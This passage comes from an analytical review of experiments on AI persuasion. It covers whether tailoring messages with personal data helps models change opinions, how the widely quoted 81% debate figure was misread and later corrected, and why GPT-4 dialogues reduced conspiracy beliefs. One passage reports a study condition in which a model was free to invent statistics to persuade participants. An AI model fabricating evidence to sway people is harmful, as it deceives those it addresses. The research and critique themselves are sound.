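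On a seven-point scale of how persuasive and interesting people found the advertisement, the personalized Rome version scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one (P = 0.008). People also said they would pay $117 more for the trip (P = 0.037). These figures compare the first advertisement each person saw. Comparing each person's two ratings gave gains about half as large, at 0.24 points and $58. For the sneakers, the gains on first viewing were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalize than a shoe.

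The generic Rome advertisement was a weak baseline, however. Its prompt specified only "a short ad", and the published example is shorter than the three personalized ones and ends in a string of hashtags. Some of the personalized ads' advantage may therefore come from longer, livelier writing that would appeal to anyone. Hackenburg and Margetts had guarded against this problem.

Liking a text more does not always make people more willing to act on it. In one study by Matz and colleagues, each participant read a single political speech about climate change. Matching the speech to their politics raised its rating by 0.23 standard deviations but did not significantly change how much they said they would donate to the politician (P = 0.48). Wei and colleagues describe recent experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's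 trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations.

The other favourable article, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, concerns a single trait, openness to experience. In four studies, British participants each rated ten political advertisements from 1 to 5. Two studies used real Facebook advertisements, and the other two used versions that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people high or low in openness. For each standard deviation between a person's openness and an advertisement's openness score, the rating fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points for real advertisements, 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 for GPT-3's. The GPT-3 result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.057). The AI-written advertisements thus showed less benefit from matching than the real ones, and participants in the four studies never saw a generic advertisement written for comparison.

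To show that such small effects could matter, the researchers simulated 100,000 responses. They report that a perfect match would "persuade" 2,490 more people than a typical mismatch. They count a person as persuaded when that person's rating of the advertisement crosses 3, the midpoint of the scale. A rating could move from 2.99 to 3.01 without any change in the person's political opinions, so the figure is not an estimate of votes gained.

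### The argument between the two camps

In a letter responding to Hackenburg and Margetts, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who both worked on the ChatGPT studies, warned against treating the result as conclusive evidence that generative AI can't make personalized persuasion more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed and pointed out that they had expected later models or other methods to do better. The two pairs disagree mainly about why Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from personalization.

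Teeny and Matz first argued that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough. Hackenburg and Margetts accept this as a possible explanation. Correct tailoring had raised the share of readers who thought the message would appeal to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves by only 4.3 pp compared with the generic message. The overlap in arguments that Argyle and colleagues later found also suggests too little tailoring, as do the openness studies. On the measure used in those studies, GPT-3's advertisements for people high and low in openness differed by only 0.07 standard deviations and ChatGPT's by 0.51, and only ChatGPT's produced a significant matching effect.

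Weak tailoring can't explain all the results. If the tailoring had been too weak to affect readers, it would have made no difference whose traits GPT-4 used. On NATO it made a large difference (P < 0.001), and the generic message still did better. The digital privacy results fit the weak-tailoring explanation much better, because correct and false targeting had practically identical effects.

The second objection was that the ten facts were "simple sociodemographics". Teeny and Matz said a null result was to be expected without the "rich psychological characteristics" they use in their own research. Hackenburg and Margetts called this puzzling. Decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender play a large part in people's political attitudes and in how they receive messages. Campaigns can also obtain this information, whereas they seldom know a voter's psychological profile.

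The reply is convincing about what campaigns can do, but less convincing about what the data can achieve. Targeting depends on predicting which argument would change a person's mind. Party may be a poor guide to that, even though it predicts very well whether someone favours stricter immigration rules. Psychological traits might be better, but the evidence Teeny and Matz could cite from their own work consisted of ratings and hypothetical prices, mostly comparing matched texts with mismatched ones. The Rome advertisement comes closest to the evidence they need, but the same study did not find the same success with sneakers.

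Neither side had tested a psychological profile against a strong generic message with attitude change as the outcome. Hackenburg and Margetts have the better evidence on political opinions, but it covers only one model, one style of prompt and ten ordinary facts about each reader. Their sample also leaned liberal and Democratic.

In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz have since proposed classifying such studies by the data they use, how complex the tailoring is and how the message reaches people. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about that work, still suggests that demographic information may be too broad and that psychological information is more promising. It adds that too much personalization could backfire if people find it invasive. It also describes individualized messages outperforming generic ones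 as a common theme of existing research. That fits the advertising studies, but not the experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts or by Argyle and colleagues.

### What a wrong guess costs

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured behaviour instead of opinions. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each person saw six short social media posts on one page, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. They could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to somebody very different. For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

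In the first experiment, correctly personalized text raised no more money than generic text, and falsely personalized text reduced donations. In the second, correctly personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts (P = 0.010). Falsely personalized posts received 11.0%, about the same as generic posts.

The gain in the second experiment is weaker evidence about language models than it looks, because it combines posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people. The researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment and mainly changed the human writers. In the first experiment, these were students and graduates trained in behavioural science, who wrote for many kinds of reader. In the second, they were ordinary Americans who wrote the personalized posts for people like themselves. Caffier and colleagues think this closer fit between writer and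 reader explains the better result. Personalization's effect on donations did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so GPT-4.5 may have contributed to the gain. But readers in the second experiment rated its personalized posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale).

False personalization had a clearer effect on ratings. In both experiments, readers found GPT-4.5's falsely personalized posts less persuasive than its generic ones. In the second, the falsely personalized posts averaged 4.55, which was 0.39 points lower than the generic posts, and correct personalization did not raise ratings. The design may have exaggerated the drop. The false profiles reversed every trait that could be reversed, and a post written for the wrong reader stands out more beside five others than it would alone in a feed. The posts also competed for the same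 ten cents, so money given to one was unavailable to the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts found a similar asymmetry when people read single messages. On average, falsely targeted messages were 3.1 percentage points less persuasive than the generic message (P = 0.016), while correctly targeted messages were no more persuasive.

One reason is that a good generic message already contains the arguments that most people accept, so a tailored message can improve on it only slightly and could do much worse. Caffier and colleagues also suggest that people who sense a message is meant for a different kind of person may find it less relevant than a neutral one.

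An example with invented numbers shows how this can make a wrong guess about a reader reduce persuasion by more than a right guess increases it. Suppose that arguments for NATO lie on a line, with national strength at one end and international cooperation at the other. Half of readers respond best to arguments at one end, and half to arguments at the other. The generic message sits in the middle, one unit from every reader. A message that fits its reader perfectly moves them by 6 percentage points, and this effect shrinks by 1 point times the square of the message's distance from the reader.

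| Message | Distance from reader | Effect | Compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 pp | +1 pp |
| Generic | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 pp | 0 |
| Wrong guess | 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 pp | −3 pp |

If p is the share of readers for whom the guess is right, targeting beats the generic message only when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3

which means that p has to exceed 0.75. A campaign that guessed right for 70% of its readers would do worse than one that knew nothing about them.

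This result depends on squaring the distance. If the message's effect fell by 1 pp for each unit of distance instead, a wrong guess would lose 1 pp, as much as a right one gains, and guessing would help whenever it was right more than half the time. The squared version seems more realistic if readers forgive an argument that is slightly off but reject one that is plainly meant for someone else.

A writer who is unsure of the reader can reduce the risk by tailoring less. In the model, if guesses are right 75% of the time, tailoring fully to the guessed end gains nothing on average. The best message lies halfway between the middle and that end and gains 0.25 pp. The complaint that GPT-4's messages were too weakly tailored therefore holds only if GPT-4 was usually right about what its readers would find convincing.

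The facts that Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 for correct targeting came from the participants themselves, so they were about as accurate as such data can be. A model can still choose the wrong argument from accurate facts. Told that a reader is 67 and conservative, it may write about military pride for someone who worries mainly about what NATO costs. The researchers would count that message as correctly targeted, even though its argument doesn't fit the reader. Enough such messages would explain why targeting with accurate data persuaded less than the generic message on China and NATO.

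## Does knowing who someone is help a model win them over in conversation?

In a conversation, people object, ask questions and explain themselves, so a model can change course if its assumptions about them were wrong, which it can't do in a single message. Personal data might therefore add less in conversation, because people's replies can provide the information the model needs, or it might add more, because the model has several chances to use the data.

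### What the famous 81% compares

The best-known evidence comes from online debates that Salvi and colleagues ran with 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant gave six facts about themselves: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then randomly paired them with GPT-4 or another participant, and either gave that opponent the six facts or withheld them. The debates covered 30 propositions, grouped by whether people tend to have weak, moderate or strong opinions on them. Combining opponent, information and opinion strength gave 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

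Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers then assigned each person a side at random. Both debaters wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion over about ten minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. When it had the six facts, the researchers prompted it to use them "astutely" to write more persuasive arguments.

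Salvi and colleagues report their results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. These are the odds that a participant's final rating lies beyond a given point on the scale, in the direction the opponent was arguing for. An 81.2% rise in the odds is a smaller rise in the chance. If 30% of people would otherwise end up beyond that point, the odds are 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives odds of 0.78, or a chance of 44%.

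The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

The 81.2% is therefore the advantage of a model with personal data over a human without it. The other widely quoted figure, that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, is the same result expressed as a probability (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644). It applies only to cases where one was more persuasive than the other.

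Replacing the human opponent with GPT-4 multiplies the odds by 1.219. Replacing the human with a GPT-4 that has the six facts multiplies them by 1.812. Personalization itself therefore multiplies the odds by 1.812 ÷ 1.219, or 1.487, an increase of 48.7%.

In every kind of debate except those against personalized GPT-4, people tended to end up closer to the side they had been assigned to argue. Writing arguments for a position may make it more convincing, so part of personalized GPT-4's advantage over humans could be that it kept people from persuading themselves. The result may not carry over to ordinary conversations, in which nobody has to defend an assigned position.

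### The direct comparison and its correction

Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that GPT-4 with personal data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it. In their September 2026 correction, they raised the P value from 0.04 to 0.07 and gave the gain as 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

The correction changes only the uncertainty of the 48.7% estimate. The data are the same, and readers could already calculate the estimate from the figures published in 2025. A P value of 0.04 would have given an interval of about +2% to +117%. The correct interval is almost the same but just includes zero. Both intervals include gains too small to notice and gains larger than personalized GPT-4's lead over humans. So a reader who found the result convincing at P = 0.04 should be only slightly less convinced now, and probably should have been less convinced to begin with.

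This comparison rests on only 150 debates with personal data and 150 without. Its standard error implies that a true gain had to be about 84% or more for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An estimated gain below about 53% could not have reached statistical significance. Salvi and colleagues now attribute the non-significant result to limited statistical power, and advise caution about crediting GPT-4's advantage entirely to personalization. The power was limited, but that isn't evidence of a real gain, because an experiment of this size would usually find no significant effect whether the true gain was small or zero.

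In the corrected article, Salvi and colleagues still claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. GPT-4's odds rose by 48.7% with this information and the humans' fell by 15.7%, so the ratio between the two effects is 1.487 ÷ 0.843, or about 1.76. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives this ratio a P value of about 0.05, with an interval from no difference to a threefold one. The claim is therefore about as uncertain as the one they withdrew. They also acknowledge that the human debaters had to read the six facts and work out how to use them within the same few minutes.

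Personalized GPT-4 still raised the odds by 70.2% compared with humans without personal data after the researchers accounted for whether participants thought their opponent was an AI. That belief could have explained the advantage, because participants who faced GPT-4 recognized it as an AI about three times out of four, and people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side. The advantage is less certain for topics on which people have strong opinions, where the estimate was +64.2% with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%.

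It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the six facts. Its writing was very similar with and without them on measures such as length, emotional tone and analytical language. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts affected which issues GPT-4 raised instead of how it wrote. That would be the most useful kind of tailoring, but Argyle and colleagues found that in single messages, personal data changed the wording much more than the arguments.

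### How later papers use the figure

Some researchers have mistaken the 81.2% for the gain from personalization. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) wrote in *Tailored Truths* that models in Salvi and colleagues' debates were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics. The mistake is easy to make because Salvi and colleagues' abstract gives the 81.2% but omits that the human debaters used for comparison had no personal data.

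*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) repeats the mistake, although it was published a month after the correction. It calls personalization "a decisive factor" and cites the 81.2% as confirmation. It mentions at one point that the comparison is with a human who had no personal data. But its sample-size calculation treats the figure as an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization, which confuses odds with probability and uses the wrong comparison.

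Their calculation shows how much the choice of figure can matter. They convert odds into standard deviations with the formula

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

An odds ratio of 1.812 gives d = 0.33, from which they calculated that they needed 731 people. The direct comparison's odds ratio of 1.487 gives d = 0.22. Detecting a difference of that size would take more than twice as many people, about 1,640. (Their experiment was about methods of training, so neither figure was a good guide to the effect they should expect.)

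Dalmiere and colleagues then recruited 835 people to read texts on ten issues, chosen because opinions on them had often changed in Salvi and colleagues' debates. GPT-4 tailored its texts to each reader's profile, but these changed opinions no more than a neutral text did (d = −0.01). The experiment had no generic GPT-4 texts for comparison, so we can't tell what the tailoring added. But it shows that a capable model with a reader's profile can still fail to persuade.

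Other researchers have described the debates accurately. For example, Wei and colleagues correctly write that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about them, and they make no claim about what that information contributed.

### A gain of less than half a point

Hackenburg and colleagues had a sample large enough to measure a small gain from personalization. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 19 models argue for positions on 707 British political issues, ranging from high-speed rail to the taxation of private schools. Participants could stop after two turns without losing any pay, but the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The three studies included 42,357 different people, or 76,977 participants if people are counted once for each study they joined. Many had more than one conversation. The researchers estimated the effect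 of personalization from roughly 92,000 persuasive conversations, and the model had information about the person in about half of them.

The researchers tried three ways of using information about each person. The simplest was to put it in the prompt and tell the model to tailor its replies. In Study 1, the information was the person's starting attitude and their written reasons for it. Studies 2 and 3 added nine items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the starting attitude and how important the person considered the issue.

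Another method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Hackenburg and colleagues used 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from Study 1. About half included information about the person, so the model could in principle learn how successful conversations used it.

The most elaborate method used a reward model, trained to score candidate replies by how much they are expected to shift opinion. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations, again including personal information in about half. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in Study 2 or 20 in Study 3, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers gave the reward model personal information in a random half of conversations to test whether it then chose better replies.

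Tappin and colleagues' algorithm picked video advertisements in a similar way, but the reward model had a narrower choice. All its candidates followed the same instructions about strategy, so it could not pick a story for one person and a list of statistics for another.

On average, personalization raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). This average combines eleven estimates, which cover different studies, kinds of model and methods, and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The first three rows of the table show the same kind of average for each method.

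| How the model used personal information | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt only | 0.39 pp | 0.14 to 0.64 pp |
| After fine-tuning on personalized conversations | 0.02 pp | −0.81 to 0.85 pp |
| With a personalized reward model | 0.67 pp | 0.24 to 1.10 pp |
| All methods together | 0.43 pp | 0.22 to 0.64 pp |

The information seems to have helped most when used with the reward model, but the reward model's lead over the simple prompt could easily be chance (P ≈ 0.27). The largest of the eleven estimates is 0.94 pp. The true gain could still exceed 1 pp in some cases, because the estimates from smaller groups are imprecise. The interval for commercial models with a reward model in Study 2, for example, reaches 2.2 pp.

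The models shifted opinion by 8.5 percentage points without personal information, so personalization made them about 5% more persuasive. The increase is nearly the same proportion of the average effect across all conditions, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at 9.4 points in a separate analysis. Other changes they made, such as different post-training, had much larger effects.

This is still the best evidence that personalization helps. The interval excludes zero by a wide margin, and filling in the missing answers of people who dropped out changes the estimate only to 0.41 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasized the effect more in the version that *Science* accepted than in their July 2025 preprint. The preprint's abstract introduces the findings with the phrase "Contrary to popular concerns", which the accepted version leaves out. There, they conclude that personalization makes AI persuasion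 more effective and note that effects this small can matter at scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that the small gain supports theories in which people differ little in how they respond to different messages. That is plausible, but poor predictions could also explain the small gain. In the earlier example of ten equally good messages, the gain was 1.54 times the spread in people's responses times the correlation between predicted and actual responses. A gain of 0.43 pp could come from a small spread of 0.5 pp and good predictions (a correlation of 0.56), or from a large spread of 2 pp and poor predictions (a correlation of 0.14). The experiments can't distinguish between the two. Better data might increase the gain a lot if the predictions are poor, but will never help much if people differ little.

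The message counts in the published tables may help explain why information collected beforehand adds so little. Participants in Study 1 sent about seven messages each, and on average they sent about 0.3 fewer when the model had information about them. The difference went in the same direction for all eight persuasion strategies in both rounds of conversations. Perhaps a model that doesn't already know why someone opposes a policy can find out by asking an extra question. If so, having the information beforehand mostly saves a little time. People may also have lost interest a little sooner in the personalized conversations.

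### Traits apart from reasons

The 0.43 pp figure combines Study 1, which did not tailor to traits, with Studies 2 and 3, which did. Hackenburg and colleagues never gave a model the traits without the reasons.

Their estimates do allow a rough comparison. Combining those from Study 1 gives a gain of 0.36 pp (0.07 to 0.66) from attitudes and reasons alone. Combining those from Studies 2 and 3 gives 0.49 pp (0.20 to 0.78) with the nine extra items. The extra items therefore seem to add about 0.13 pp (−0.29 to +0.55). This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because the studies also differed in their models and methods, but it gives no sign that adding someone's age, party and ideology helps much once a model has their attitudes and reasons.

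Timm and colleagues used a better design for this question but a tiny sample. Their 33 participants each took part in six interactions, for a total of 198. Each person debated GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, four times and twice read a fixed argument by a human or the model. The study used 29 topics on which the researchers expected people to be open to persuasion, such as space tourism. Unlike in Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants argued for the side they favoured.

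In every debate, the model received the participant's starting opinion and their short explanation of it. In the "personalized" debates, it also received their age, gender, profession, education, the country where they had spent the most time, and their scores on a brief personality questionnaire. The difference between the "personalized" and "simple" debates therefore measures the effect of adding these traits when the model already has the participant's opinion and explanation.

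The personalized debates moved people less than the simple debates did, by 0.48 points rather than 0.78 on a seven-point scale, and 34% of people moved in the intended direction instead of 43%. But if we treat the two averages as independent, the interval around the −0.30-point difference runs from about −0.96 to +0.35, or from a loss of 16 pp to a gain of 6 pp on a scale from 0 to 100. The sample of 33 people is too small to rule out much besides a very large benefit from traits.

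Timm and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that the personalized model spent much of each reply empathizing and restating its opponent's view, which left less space for facts and arguments. Something similar may have happened in Hackenburg and Margetts's messages on China and NATO.

Timm and colleagues emphasize a different result. A "mixed" version moved 51% of people in the intended direction, whereas the fixed arguments by humans moved 32%. In the mixed version, one copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the participant, another supplied suitable statistics, which it was free to invent, and a third wrote the reply. It therefore differed from the human texts in author, format, honesty of the evidence and amount of planning, as well as in personalization. The result is almost no evidence about which of these made the difference. The mixed version's advantage over the simple debates,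 1.15 points against 0.78, is well within the margin of error.

Outside politics, people may have no existing opinions or reasons for a model to respond to. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment with 407 people in a fictional situation, which none of them could have known about beforehand. An AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation, and the researchers varied whether it used the person's context and whether it was warm. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded, but neither context nor warmth increased persuasion through trust. People tended to follow the assistant over the expert even when its advice was not personalized. As in the political experiments, most of the persuasion did not require personal data.

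### Do the studies disagree?

Reviews of this literature often describe the evidence as mixed or conflicting. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether personalization adds to AI persuasion as mixed, including in conversations. Caffier and colleagues describe both earlier research and the results of their own two donation experiments as mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings "conflicting" because a 2024 study found that messages tailored to psychological profiles did significantly better than generic ones, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects.

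Some of this conflict comes from lumping together ratings of a text and changes of opinion, and some from treating a small study's non-significant result as evidence that personalization doesn't help.

No published meta-analysis combines results from multiple studies to estimate how personalized persuasion compares with generic persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* identified only one study that explicitly used personalization. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, combined 12 estimates from 8 studies and found practically no difference between models and humans (0.01 standard deviations, P = 0.773), but it did not compare personalized with generic persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists personalization among six factors that affect persuasiveness but does not pool the results.

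The main experiments can be put roughly on a common scale. The formula that Dalmiere and colleagues used converts the 48.7% rise in odds to 0.22 standard deviations. The standard errors that Hackenburg and colleagues published imply that final ratings in their experiments had a standard deviation of about 16 pp after adjusting for starting attitudes. On that scale, the gain in the debates would be 0.22 × 16, or about 3.5 pp.

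| Experiment | Personal information | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | Reasons, with or without traits | +0.4 pp | +0.2 to +0.6 pp |
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | Six traits | +3.5 pp | −0.3 to +7.3 pp |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, static messages | One to nine traits | −1.4 pp | −3.6 to +0.8 pp |
| Timm and colleagues, debates | Traits and personality, added to reasons | −5 pp | −16 to +6 pp |

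The four estimates differ widely, but all their intervals include a gain of 0.4 pp. If that were the true gain in every experiment, chance alone would make the estimates differ at least this much about one time in nine, so the spread doesn't show that the true gain varies between experiments. A simple weighted average of the four is 0.42 pp, with nearly 99% of the weight coming from Hackenburg and colleagues. The estimates differ in precision largely because the experiments differ in size. Salvi and colleagues' comparison used 300 debates, and would have needed more than 20,000 with personal data and as many without to reliably detect a gain of 0.43 pp.

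Personal data could still have helped more in Salvi and colleagues' debates than in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations. Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random, so many participants defended a position they didn't hold, and GPT-4 could learn little about their own reasons from what they wrote. Their party and education might then have been the best clues available. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, people expressed their own views, so even a model without prior information could learn what mattered to them. If this explanation is right, personal data helps most when a model can't find out what a person thinks, which is seldom the case in a real conversation.

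The gain probably also varies between issues, as it did in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, so an average over 707 issues could conceal many larger gains and losses. The average is therefore only a rough guide for a campaign, which usually cares about one issue. To get a better estimate, the campaign would have to test personalized conversations against generic ones on its own issue, with thousands of people. It could use the same test to look for a better generic argument.

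## Why did conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

Beliefs in conspiracy theories seem harder to change than opinions about high-speed rail. Psychologists have mostly explained these beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a wish for control, certainty or a feeling of being unique, and someone who wants to believe a theory can ignore the facts against it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed a simpler explanation, that earlier attempts at debunking failed because standard rebuttals missed much of the evidence that convinced each believer. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, though much of it is wrong, and two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence. A language model has information about almost any theory and can reply to whatever evidence a person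 mentions.

### Three rounds of rebuttal

In January 2024, Costello and colleagues asked a sample of Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence or events that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept the 774 people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at least 50 and agreed that the summary was accurate.

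The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of the believers in a conspiracy theory to a conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk them out of it. The model's instructions included the theory, the person's reasons and confidence rating, and a direction to be very persuasive. The person's written reasons also served as the opening message, so the model's first reply rebutted them. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies were often hundreds of words long, and Costello described them as page-long and highly detailed in remarks published by Neuroscience News.

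The other 40% talked with the model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, all participants rated the same sentence again.

Confidence fell by 16.8 percentage points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In a second study, with slightly different questions, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The widely quoted figure of about 20% is the fall as a share of initial confidence. For example, a drop from 80 to 64 is 16 points, or 20%. In the first study, 27% of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group, so most believers became less sure of their theory without giving it up.

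These effects are larger than the 9.4 pp average in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations. But the conspiracy studies included only people whose belief started at 50 or above, and the published figures imply that the average starting belief in the first study was about 82. Their belief therefore had much more room to fall than a typical person's view on a political issue has to move.

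The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of theory, at about 11 pp for claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 12 pp for theories about COVID-19. Even among people who considered their theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell 5.8 pp more than in the control group, although the interval (0.3 to 11.4) only just excludes zero. Estimated effects ranged from 7 to 21 pp across subgroups, and belief fell most among people who trusted AI and public institutions. These differences show who is easier to persuade, but not whether a different argument would have worked better on the others.

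Costello and colleagues contacted the first study's participants again after ten days (631 responded) and two months (529 responded). Average confidence had changed by less than 1 pp since the end of the conversation. The effect was still 12.7 pp when the researchers assumed that people who missed the follow-up had returned to their initial confidence. If participants had only been agreeing with the AI out of politeness, we would expect much more of the effect to have disappeared by then.

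### What the researchers meant by "personalized"

Costello and colleagues called these conversations personalized because GPT-4 Turbo replied to each person's own evidence. This is answering stated reasons. The researchers also asked participants about their age, politics and religion, but the instructions they describe gave the model only the theory, the reasons and the confidence rating. The public version of the chatbot, DebunkBot, received the same three items, according to the instructions quoted by Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*. (In an experiment on election denial, conversations tailored to people's values did no better than conversations tailored to information, as Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found in *Dialogues on Democracy*.)

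The experiment doesn't show how much knowing people's reasons helped GPT-4 Turbo persuade them. The control group read nothing about their theory, so the 16.8 pp reduction in belief is the combined effect of the facts, the length of the replies, the back-and-forth and the tailoring.

Measuring the effect of tailoring would require a third group, in which the same model argued at the same length against each participant's theory without knowing why the participant believed it. The model would still need to know which theory to discuss, because participants chose their own and a generic message about the wrong one would be a very weak comparison. In most of the political experiments, the researchers chose the issue, so even a generic message was about the right subject.

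The article's abstract suggests that earlier corrections may have failed because their evidence was "insufficiently compelling and tailored". The experiment tests these two explanations together. If the replies worked because they were long, specific and well informed, they might have worked nearly as well on anyone who held the same theory. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters much more than the researchers had thought, provided that it relates to what people believe. The claim that evidence matters more follows from the results, but the researchers didn't separately test whether it has to relate to people's beliefs.

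Earlier research is a poor guide to how well a good generic rebuttal would work on people who believe a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 273 estimates in which attempts to counter conspiracy beliefs had an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in their own two studies. But they point out that much of the earlier work had different aims. Some researchers tried to make people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general. Others showed arguments against a particular theory to randomly chosen people, many of whom may never have believed it and so had no belief to reduce.

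### Screening errors and corrected data

In June 2026, *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the article, which is how a journal warns readers while it looks into a possible problem. The notice, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the article and the published analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a mistake in merging code had left stray rows in the public dataset.

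Costello and colleagues had reported the errors to *Science* themselves, after learning that some of their published values were hard to reproduce. They told the journal that the results of a corrected analysis had the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

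In September 2026 they added corrected data to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*.

| | Original article | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| People in the first study | 774 | 748 |
| People in the second study | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Total given in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Fall in belief | About 20% | About 20% |

The 2,044 people in the corrected abstract are those in the main analyses, who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The corrected abstract still reports that the effect lasted two months. Costello and colleagues have also prepared corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, as is usual for a formal correction.

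The more precise estimates of 16.8 and 12.3 pp come from the original analysis, so they may be slightly off, but they are unlikely to be badly wrong. The correction removed the most people from the second study, about 13% of its sample. Even if it changed nothing else, and the conversations had reduced those people's confidence by an implausible 40 pp on average, the effect on everyone else would still be about 8 pp.

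Unlike the correction to Salvi and colleagues' debates, this one has no bearing on how much personalization adds.

Other researchers have obtained similar results. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande et al., 2026) followed the original procedure with 554 people in the US and UK who had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. The participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, confidence in the theories fell by 7.9 percentage points more than in the control group (5.4 to 10.4). This clearly replicates the first study's finding, but the effect is about half as large.

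Dollman's analysis of the public DebunkBot website is less informative because the website has no control group. Of the visitors who finished a conversation and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. Most of these visitors were Democrats, many had a master's degree or a doctorate, and some had probably come to test the chatbot.

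### What happens without counterevidence

A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo involves politeness, attention and a lot of text as well as facts, and any of these might change someone's mind. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested which ones matter. They randomly assigned 1,297 people to different conversations with GPT-4, including eight versions of the debunking treatment.

The effect persisted through most of the changes. GPT-4 still reduced belief when the researchers told participants that it aimed to change their minds, and when they asked participants to debate it. The effect also persisted when GPT-4 gave concise replies, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when GPT-4 had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

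This fits the weak results of Argyle and colleagues' motivational interviews, which also used no arguments. Attention and a friendly tone do not seem to be enough to persuade people.

The versions that worked may not have worked equally well. If the researchers divided people evenly, each version had about 160 participants. With a standard deviation of 20 pp, comparing groups of that size reliably reveals only differences of about 6 pp or more. Concise replies could therefore have been a few points less effective without anyone noticing. The difference between no effect and the usual fall of 10 pp or more is much easier to detect.

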